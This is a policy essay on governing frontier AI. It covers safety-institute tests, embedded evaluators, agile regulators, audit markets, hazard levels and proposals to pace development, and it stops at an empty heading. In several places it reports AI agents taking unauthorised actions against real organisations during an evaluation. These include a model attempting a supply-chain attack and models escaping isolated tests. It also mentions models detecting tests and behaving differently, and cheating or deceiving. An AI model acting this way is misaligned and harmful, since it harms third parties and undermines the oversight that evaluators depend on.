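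Testing itself has become risky. During what should have been a routine cyber evaluation at the institute, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident, tightened the security of its tests, and later published an analysis of why the model, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack. The institute deserves credit for its openness, but it caused the kind of incident it exists to prevent. A government that expands its testing will need to spend part of the budget on containment.

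None of this is much of an argument against having an institute, since a government without one would know even less, but it does affect how officials should read test results. A model that shows a dangerous ability in a test has that ability. If it shows none, it may be safe, the testers may have devoted too few resources to the test, or the model may have detected the test and behaved differently. Institutes are therefore better at finding dangerous abilities than at certifying that a model is safe, and a law that treats a pass as permission to release would rely on the tests for assurance they cannot currently provide.

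### Evaluators inside the companies

An institute may also test a model too late in its development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Like rules that apply only at release, such tests would have come too late for the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. They also miss risks that depend on the company rather than the model, such as monitoring that doesn't cover every place where staff use the system. The British institute says it has privileged access to companies' development approaches, but The New York Times reports that its researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained.

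As a remedy, Apollo proposes embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access inside an AI company. Apollo does this work itself, so it benefits if the idea spreads. Amodei made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan for pacing frontier AI development. He wants them to report incidents, check that a company keeps its safety commitments, and assess the training process as well as finished models. He cites the precedent of banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

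Anthropic began the arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the material and publish their reasoned conclusions. Сизов's Ukrainian-language report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), gives the terms in the most detail. METR's staff get company laptops, desks and internal tools. Anthropic can require them to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture, but it can't stop them publishing.

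OpenAI followed with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026. It chose four assessors and gave each a defined task:

- Apollo Research is studying whether models try to undermine human control of them, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
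- Transluce is checking whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the length of the work as six weeks.
- Goodfire is analysing the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the longer extracts in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) allow a fairly close comparison with Anthropic's terms.

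| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, records and staff, within an agreed scope |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it in narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI can ask for it to protect confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
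| Right to discuss redactions | Yes, including whether they were justified | Yes, including how they affect the conclusions |
| What staff say | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or its own proof, before publishing it |

The last row could matter a great deal. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, and Apollo finds no record of it. Apollo can't publish the claim unless OpenAI confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions, but readers would not learn what the engineer said.

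Sam Altman had promised evaluators employee-level access in September. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors but says the pilot doesn't meet that promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than Altman had described. Mowshowitz adds that Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

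### How independent they are

METR's first results from inside Anthropic came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators wrote that they could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk. However, Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the narrow categories it described in October. This may be because the work began in August, before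 Anthropic announced those categories. It is better that readers know about the redactions, but they still can't check most of the reasons for METR's conclusions and have to trust its judgment.

There is some evidence that METR's assessments are worth having. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early-warning threshold. An evaluator that simply did what Anthropic wanted would probably have left out the second point.

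Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks the whole arrangement is misconceived. A month before Anthropic published its terms, Gyges argued that METR has too few staff, is too close to the people it assesses, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges suggests that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

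The complaint about authority seems the strongest of these, because it would still apply if METR were much larger and knew nobody at Anthropic. A bank examiner works for the state. The bank can't send the examiner away or decide what the regulator may read, and the regulator can act on what the examiner finds. METR can probably see more of Anthropic than the British institute can, but it is there because Anthropic invited it. Amodei accepts part of this point, since he wants governments to require other frontier companies to match the arrangement. The SAFE AI Act would go further by sending in government evaluators, and Congress would have to fund their hiring.

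## The case for regulators that can change their rules quickly

METR can study Anthropic's models but can't order the company to change them. Congress could require changes by law, but the law might take years to write and several more to correct. People who favour agile regulators want a public body that has the expertise of an institute like METR and can change binding rules without waiting for a new law.

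Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, made this case in 2023 in Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*. He thinks American regulation still reflects the factory age. Congress followed the ideas of Frederick W. Taylor, a management theorist who believed good results came from making everyone use the same method, so agencies wrote detailed instructions and enforced them. Wheeler argues this worked because industry changed slowly enough for the instructions to stay relevant. He wants regulators to drop Taylor's approach, as technology companies did long ago.

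His alternative borrows from technical standards. Mobile phone networks have gone from the first generation to the fifth because companies keep revising the standards they share. Wheeler would regulate companies' behaviour in a similar way:

1. An agency names a problem and sets a timetable.
2. It publishes its own report on the harm and the possible remedies.
3. Experts from industry, civil society and government draft a code of conduct.
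4. The agency approves or edits the code line by line.
5. The agency enforces the code.
6. An advisory group tracks the results and flags new problems, which starts the process again.

The first code might take as long as an ordinary regulation, but updating an outdated code is faster because nobody has to persuade Congress to do it.

Wheeler has kept this view as the industry has made more promises. In Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026), published in February, he asked for an independent expert agency with "ongoing authority to adapt oversight as technology evolves". In September, Wheeler (2026), in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, stressed the need to make AI companies' decisions serve the public interest. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objected that the September White House accord left the companies free to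 define their own oversight. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) likewise concluded that the accord would need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

### Writing a law that can change

How quickly a regulator can change its rules depends largely on the statute that creates it. Congress can set a broad duty and leave the detailed standards to an agency, so that the standards can change with the models while the duty stays the same. The Senate draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) does something like this by giving AI companies a duty of care, a general obligation to find and reduce the harm their products may cause.

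Wheeler cites the Telecommunications Act of 1996 as a precedent. Congress told the FCC to find and remove the chokepoints that let established companies shut out competitors, and did not try to predict where digital technology would go. The FCC responded with more than 100 rulemakings and other actions. The results were mixed. Brookings recounts that the largest companies still won and that much of the old AT&T telephone monopoly has recombined. So a broad duty can let an agency keep working on technology that legislators never described, but it doesn't guarantee the outcome they wanted.

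Congress can also put a list or a number in a statute and let an agency amend it. American drug law has worked this way for decades. In 1984 Congress let the government ban new drugs temporarily, because chemists were altering banned molecules faster than officials could add the new versions to the list. In 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration used that power to ban a whole class of fentanyl-like chemicals. Congress extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2025. An AI regulator would have a harder job, though, because nobody can define a dangerous model as precisely as chemists can define a family of molecules.

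An agency may fail to use its powers. Kornbluh therefore wants firm deadlines, with default rules that take effect if the agency misses them, as in American hazardous-waste law. In 1984 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set standards for treating hazardous waste before companies buried it. If the EPA had not set a standard for a type of waste by the final deadline in May 1990, the law would have banned burying that waste at all. The agency issued the last batch of standards that month.

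Companies often benefit when a regulator is late, but this default meant that companies with waste to bury needed the EPA to finish its work. By contrast, if a law let AI developers release their models whenever an agency missed its deadline, developers would lose nothing when the agency was too short of staff to do its job.

Sunset clauses address outdated rules by making a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. Several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 had such dates. When one arrived in June 2015, Congress had to make a decision, and it ended the government's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which Edward Snowden had exposed two years earlier. An expiry date is riskier for an AI safety law, because a deadlocked Congress could let the law lapse with nothing to replace it.

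A review clause avoids that danger by requiring officials to reconsider a rule while it stays in force, but they can do so and change nothing. Federal law requires the EPA to review its air-quality standards every five years. The agency set a limit for lead in 1978 and did not tighten it until 2008, when it cut it by 90%.

### Trying rules out in a sandbox

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product under relaxed rules for a limited time, in return for closer supervision. Officials can see what goes wrong before they write permanent rules. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) lists Utah's sandboxes among the state initiatives Washington could have learned from. Utah's AI office began by studying mental-health chatbots, and the state passed a law on them in 2025.

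This suits a product whose failures stay within the trial, such as a chatbot with a few hundred users. The failures of a frontier model with strong hacking skills may not stay there, since OpenAI's models reached another company's systems during a test that was supposed to be isolated.

### Private auditors under public supervision

In a regulatory market, the government decides what safety outcome it wants and licenses private firms to check for it. Each developer must hire one of those firms. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark have proposed this for AI. They hope competition will push the firms to keep improving their methods, so that the government would not have to invent every new test.

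However, a developer may prefer the least demanding auditor. Europe has regulated medical devices in a similar way for decades. Manufacturers choose and pay a private certifier that a national authority has approved. One of these certifiers approved the quality system of PIP, a French company that was filling breast implants with industrial silicone. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. A regulatory market therefore needs a supervisor that checks the auditors' work and can take away their licences.

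American legislators have begun to build parts of such a market. Illinois became the first state to require third-party audits of AI models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would license private verifiers. The Government Accountability Office would report each year on whether they remained independent of the companies they audit, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Americans for Responsible Innovation would accept only government-approved auditors and wants the government to keep the power to act when those auditors fail.

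In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a single industry-funded body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA is not part of the government but gets its authority from the Securities and Exchange Commission (Claims Journal, 2026). Under his proposal, a board of independent technical experts would review models, and industry funding would pay for staff and computing that a government budget might not cover. Lawfare supports the same general model as an answer to AI's collective action problem, in which no company wants to restrain itself unless its rivals do too.

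Google has an interest in how such a regulator is designed. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, presents an industry-backed standards body as a "nimble" option, but the audits it would verify are voluntary. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, proposes that industry fund shared testing tools and that institutions with a record of serving the public run the evaluations. That seems better, because the companies would pay for the tools without evaluating themselves.

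The electricity industry shows why the public supervisor needs real powers. In 1968, North American power companies set up a reliability council with voluntary standards. In 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people, and investigators found that a utility had violated several of those standards. Two years later, Congress provided for mandatory standards, with a federal commission overseeing the industry's body.

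### What soft law can do

Marchant's soft law is the quickest of these tools, since a professional body can publish a guideline without anyone's permission. He accepts that most programmes lack a way to make companies comply, but he thinks some do better. In Carnegie Council, he gives the example of stem-cell research, where leading journals refuse to publish scientists who can't show that they followed agreed standards. Scientists who ignore the standards will struggle to build a career, even though no court enforces them.

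Insurers and courts can apply similar pressure. An insurer may refuse to cover a company that ignores an accepted guideline, and a court may hold the company liable for the resulting harm. Marchant found that soft law worked better when it had some credible indirect enforcement of this kind and when people saw it as legitimate.

AI companies have no obvious equivalent of the journals. Marchant himself notes that companies follow guidelines most readily when doing so helps them, for example by making their products work together, and that AI guidelines often ask them to give up profit. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Soft law is still useful for trying out rules, because a regulator can later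 make a successful guideline binding, and dropping a failed one doesn't require repealing a statute.

### A new model under Senator Kelly's framework

Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, has proposed a system that combines several of these tools. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, released on 17 November 2026 according to Targeted News Service, he calls for the government to sort models into hazard levels and require safeguards for each. The Department of Energy already does this for nuclear facilities, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) does it for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes.

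NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to publish the levels. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test them against real incidents. Federal examiners inside the companies would then check whether each model's safeguards matched its level.

Suppose the agencies create four levels. A developer expects its next model to reach level 2 for hacking and protects it accordingly. Partway through training, the examiners find that the model can break into a company's network without help, which puts it at level 3. The agencies don't need to change any rules, because the rules already include safeguards for level 3. But the developer may not have those safeguards ready, and better protection against theft could take months to build.

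Kelly doesn't say whether the developer would have to stop training during those months or could continue while it improves its security. He also doesn't say whether staff could keep using the model or who would settle a dispute over its rating. Legislators could close most of this gap by requiring developers to prepare safeguards one level above their forecast and to halt work on any model that needs stronger safeguards than it has. Halting a training run is expensive, so developers would have good reason not to forecast too low.

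If a model goes beyond level 4, or is dangerous in a way the scale omits, the agencies would have to write a new rule. If that took another six months, the public might already be able to download a model with similar hacking skills, since the British institute found recent open models only four to seven months behind closed ones. A default of the kind Kornbluh recommends would help by applying the strictest existing safeguards from the day the danger is discovered until the agencies decide. Kelly's framework includes a deadline for the agencies but no default if they miss it.

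Six months may be too short even for the first edition. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework depended on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that do not exist yet and would take years to develop. Kelly's agencies would face much the same shortage. Funding is also short. According to Axios, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the federal testing centre needs $84 million a year to carry out the president's AI action plan, several times what it gets.

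The CDC and the National Institutes of Health first published their biosafety levels in 1984 and had revised the guidance only five times by 2020, about once every seven years, even though they never needed Congress to act. A similar pace could be too slow for rules on language models, which, unlike microbes, improve several times a year.

### Discretion and capture

An agency with wide discretion gives companies a lot to lobby for. Kornbluh thinks America's expert agencies were suffering from regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, before AI arrived. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

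Wheeler also takes regulatory capture seriously. He distrusts a system that relies on licensing, which Sam Altman proposed to the Senate in May 2023, because a licence can protect the companies that already have one. New competitors must persuade an agency to license them before they can sell anything, and large companies have more influence with that agency. Altman's support for regulation may have been sincere, but Brookings also recounts that nine days after his testimony he warned that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the EU's planned law.

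A fixed statute doesn't prevent capture, since lobbyists work on legislatures too, but an agile regulator gives them more chances. Few of the journalists and campaigners who can follow one big vote in Congress could follow 100 rulemakings. Wheeler's process offers some protection, since the agency must publish its own analysis before industry helps to draft a code, and must approve each line afterwards. This protection only works if the agency has experts who can tell when the companies are wrong. In The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI’s Frontier*, John Nay and Troy Paredes urge agencies to hire more technologists, though mainly so that regulation will accommodate AI. Both work for Norm Ai, which sells AI for legal and compliance work.

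### Rules that keep moving

Companies also need predictable rules. A standard could change during the months a developer spends training a model. Large companies can absorb that risk more easily than small ones, so frequent changes may favour the companies that Wheeler wants to keep in check.

Some rule changes are harder for developers to adapt to than others. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors cut the time allowed for reporting an incident from 15 days in the earlier discussion draft to 72 hours in the Act itself. A company could adapt to that with a new procedure and some staff on call, but new security requirements might mean rebuilding a data centre. A sensible regulator would change reporting rules quickly, give long notice of expensive requirements, and keep an emergency power for urgent dangers. Developers would still face some uncertainty, but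 they already do, because officials without clear powers can act without notice.

### What the Supreme Court has changed

Agile regulation has become legally harder in the United States since Wheeler's 2023 essay. For forty years, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). The Court has also allowed the president to fire the heads of most independent agencies at will, as Kornbluh notes.

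Suppose a statute covers models that pose "serious risks", and the agency decides that the phrase includes a danger nobody had thought of when Congress voted. If a developer sues, the judge now decides what the phrase means, whereas under the old practice the agency would have won if its reading was reasonable. Courts have therefore taken over much of the room to adapt that agencies used to get from vague language.

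Congress can avoid part of the problem by clearly giving decisions to an agency, which the 2024 ruling still requires judges to respect within constitutional limits. A law that tells an agency to define hazard levels and revise them as models change would therefore be much safer in court than one that relies on a vague phrase. Kornbluh's proposals also suit the ruling, because specific duties and automatic defaults leave less for judges to interpret. She would also let citizens and state attorneys general enforce the rules, in case a federal agency won't.

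Careful drafting does less to limit the president's power to fire officials. An agency head who blocks a popular model, or one made by a political ally, could be fired the same week. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, favours independent standards and audits over a regulator controlled by the White House. That would help, but a private body modelled on FINRA would still take its authority from a federal agency, and the president may be able to replace that agency's leaders.

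These rulings largely don't apply to state regulators, which makes California's recommendations more attractive to people who want an agile regulator soon. It also makes federal pre-emption more consequential. The Senate draft would override state AI laws, so it could remove the more independent regulators while creating a federal one that answers to the president.

### The evidence that agile methods work

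Nobody has yet run an agile regulator for frontier models, so the evidence comes from other industries. It is thin, and advocates sometimes overstate it. In *Agile AI governance*, Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga write that organisations with systematic monitoring have fewer delays in deploying AI, but they give no figures. One of their examples of continuous monitoring is a product from Cognizant, where Banifatemi works.

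The histories of drug, waste and electricity regulation are more informative. They support the modest claim that agencies can move faster than legislatures when they have a clear power, and are more likely to use it when delay has a consequence. The EPA met its hazardous-waste deadline when the industry faced the threat of a ban, but left its lead limit unchanged for thirty years under a review clause. But none of these agencies had to regulate something that changed as quickly as language models. The Council on Foreign Relations says that no public or private institution has evaluated frontier models at scale, and an agile regulator would need to do that before it could know which rules to change.

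The American government has moved quickly without such a regulator. On 12 June 2026 it used an export-control directive against Anthropic's Fable 5, an action that Third Way's *Check Before Launch* describes as opaque and ad hoc. Concern about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 led to a second improvised intervention that summer, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). An agile regulator might not be any faster, but developers could read its standard in advance and challenge decisions they thought were wrong.

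## The case for slowing AI development itself

People who want new laws, safety institutes or agile regulators are trying to speed government up. Others doubt that government can keep up with the current rate of AI progress, and conclude that AI companies should slow down.

"Slowing down" can mean a pause, a speed limit or a ban. A pause stops some kind of development until a set date or until developers meet a condition. A speed limit lets development continue, but more slowly. A ban permanently rules out a certain kind of system. For example, a ban could prevent companies from ever building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, whereas a speed limit would only delay it.

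A speed limit can also be mild. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes one signatory, former White House AI adviser Dean Ball, as wanting a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's". Ball's version would let progress speed up and limit only how much it accelerates.

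### Why extra time might be useful now

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He thinks this has made AI advance drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. The second is the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. He worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents that behaved just as badly could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

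Amodei thinks that researchers could not have made good use of extra time in 2023, when the open letter called for a pause. The models of the time were too weak to act as coherent agents or to deceive anyone in a significant way, so studying them would have taught researchers little about how to control powerful AI. Current models cheat, deceive and hack, so researchers can study how that happens and test remedies. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

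The comparison with bacteria works well for safety research but less well for government. A legislature doesn't need a dangerous model to fund a testing centre or hire engineers, and a pause in 2023 would have given it more time to do both. Amodei's reasoning could also justify putting off a slowdown indefinitely, since next year's models will be even more informative to study than this year's. The best time to slow down would be when models are capable enough for researchers to learn from them but not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, though nobody knows how long that period will last.

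### Three steps, then five principles

Amodei's September plan had three steps, which he said did not have to happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators ongoing access, so that outsiders can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

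Anthropic committed itself to the first step straight away. The other two depend on rivals and governments.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Three of them (risk assessments, mandatory testing and embedded evaluators) resemble proposals already before Congress. The principles would let the government block the training and internal use of a dangerous model as well as its release, which goes further than the plan Anthropic published in June. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

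The last two principles would slow development directly. One would require a waiting period before a new model can help build the next. The other would set capability thresholds that a company could not pass without matching improvements in safety and security.

### How a waiting period would work

Suppose a company finishes training a model in March that is much better at AI research than its predecessor. Today, its staff can start using the new model to develop the next one the same day. Amodei wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, so they would have to use the old model for that work until May or June. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

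The aim is to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, and that one builds another, without human intervention or understanding. AI can't do this yet, but he thinks it may be able to soon, and he thinks no company should let it. He compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. During those two weeks, it will not use a frontier-advancing model for research to make future models more capable, though Parekh notes that safety and security staff can use the model immediately.

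Two groups of forecasters have estimated how much such waits would delay AI development. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes for the AI Futures Project, which models how AI progress might unfold. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran that group's latest model.

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
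|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days |
| AI can automate nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | About 3.5 to 5 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, for a wait of 60 days |

The delays are short because research continues during the wait, using an older model that is only slightly worse. The two sets of figures agree fairly well, but this is weak confirmation because both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling. Lifland stresses that his estimates are highly uncertain.

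If the figures are roughly right, a 60-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by about four months, well short of the year or two Amodei hopes for. At the same rate, a one-year delay would require a waiting period of nearly six months. An agency could set one that long, but Amodei's opening proposal would not meet his goal without other measures.

A regulator would also have to decide which models count as new. A developer could avoid the wait by improving a model in many small steps, none of which made it "significantly" more capable. Lifland's estimates generously assume that every small improvement would trigger the wait. The exemption for safety work raises a similar problem, because research into why models cheat during training can also make them more useful. Embedded evaluators could help, since they would see which projects used the new model.

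Anthropic has also delayed pretraining of its next model, the stage when a model learns from large amounts of text, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as calling this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's model suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues during it, although he thinks that figure is slightly too low. Both assessments could be right, since six weeks may matter a good deal to Anthropic's competitive position but make almost no difference to when AI becomes dangerous.

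### Limits on computing and capability

Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Developers need computing power to run the experiments that show which ideas work. Under a cap, even a company with a brilliant AI researcher working around the clock could test only a limited number of its ideas each month.

Unlike a capability threshold, a cap does not require anyone to judge whether a particular model is safe. Lifland thinks such judgments would be contested because the science of risk assessment is too immature. With a cap, though, inspectors would need to distinguish computing used for research from computing used to serve customers, and better algorithms would let a company learn more from the same number of operations.

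In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for thresholds that limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before crossing each threshold.

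To measure capability, OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. It is the inverse of the average probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that typically gives the right word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, the same as guessing among ten equally likely words.

Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, is easy to calculate and hard to dispute, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the model is. Developers train a model further after it has learned to predict text, and that later training can make it much better at hacking without improving its perplexity. The score also doesn't directly measure how far a model outperforms people. OpenAI's proposal would partly address this by tying the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. But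 it doesn't specify where that threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

### Calls to stop

Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable". He wants AI's benefits, thinks it can be built safely, and doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first. Anthropic had earlier been more open to the idea. Scientific American reported that the company floated a global mechanism to slow or even pause development, loosely modelled on treaties covering intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The leading companies would have had to take part and show credibly that they had slowed down.

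Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to control superintelligence. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström goes further, arguing that companies should stop even if their rivals do not. In an earlier post, he compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 85 would have been more accurate than 50.

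Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. He was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). MeriTalk reported that the bill, which Representative Greg Casar also sponsors, would permanently prohibit the development and deployment of superintelligent systems, create a cabinet-level agency, and pause advanced AI development until Congress established federal safety rules.

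Developers can now keep working while legislators argue, but under the pause in the Sanders bill they would have to wait for legislators to finish. The pause works like the default ban in the 1984 hazardous-waste law. The risk is that a deadlocked Congress could prolong it for years without ever deciding to.

The Sanders bill would prohibit a kind of system, whereas the proposals aimed specifically at self-improvement mostly stop short of a ban. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have the federal testing centre track self-improvement, and California's November recommendations would let the state cap it. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most advanced models in an emergency, but it would not limit the speed of development in normal times. The Homeland Security Department could order developers to use that ability,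 according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026).

### Who would gain from a slowdown

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan obvious regulatory capture. He says the rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI leaders beg*), particularly when a company sells a single family of models. He argues that the plan can't work for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting.

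The concern about fixed costs is reasonable, since audits burden small companies more. However, Amodei's rules would apply only at or near the frontier, so most makers of small custom models would be exempt. VandeHei and Allen reply instead that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove the safeguards. Supporters of pacing can't fully rely on both replies, because exempting small models would leave their dangers unaddressed.

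The charge of regulatory capture fits the waiting period poorly, because the wait falls hardest on whoever is ahead, and a competitor that is still catching up may not have to wait at all. A company trying to protect its lead would be unlikely to choose that rule, though it might well choose expensive audits.

Karpf objects to companies setting their own pace. He accepts that Amodei is sincere, but says the proposals in the September plan all benefit Anthropic, which can revise them whenever they get in its way. Like Gyges, he worries that the evaluators lack authority, and he thinks only government enforcement would fix this. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he expects evaluators earning a fifth as much would eventually apply for one. He compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen,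 before the company collapsed in 2001.

Amodei partly answers this in his November essay, where he calls for a legal mandate as "the only way to ensure universal compliance". *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as also saying that states should mostly be free to pass stronger laws, and that obeying a federal law should not protect companies from being sued. Anthropic's lobbying will show whether the company prefers these terms or the weaker draft bill that leaked from it in October, which would have overridden some state laws.

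Karpf's prediction that commercial interests would win also has some support. Anthropic chose to wait 14 days when its chief executive was recommending at least 60. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) attributed this to the difficulty of balancing safety against pressure from investors. Anthropic had gone public that month, and its shares had briefly fallen below their offer price. But a sincere company would also hesitate to wait 90 days alone when its rivals were only a few months behind. The short wait is therefore better evidence that voluntary limits will be weak than that Anthropic acted in bad faith.

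### Competition with China

If American companies slow down and Chinese companies don't, an authoritarian government may end up controlling the most powerful systems. Many people who fear AI's risks, including Amodei, take this objection seriously. According to Parekh, Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China.

A lead of that size could cover the roughly four months that a 60-day wait would add, but not the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. That would require either a longer lead or an agreement with China. Amodei wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to lengthen the lead, and Mowshowitz says he backs three bills for this purpose. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells these chips, dissented from the September call and has long argued with Amodei about China.

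Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI development to show China it is serious, and that the two countries should then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The plan accounts for how short the American lead is, but China could use the months of negotiation to catch up.

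The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei welcomed the move. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the call. Neither measure would limit the pace of AI development, and a treaty that did would need a way to detect cheating.

### Antitrust law

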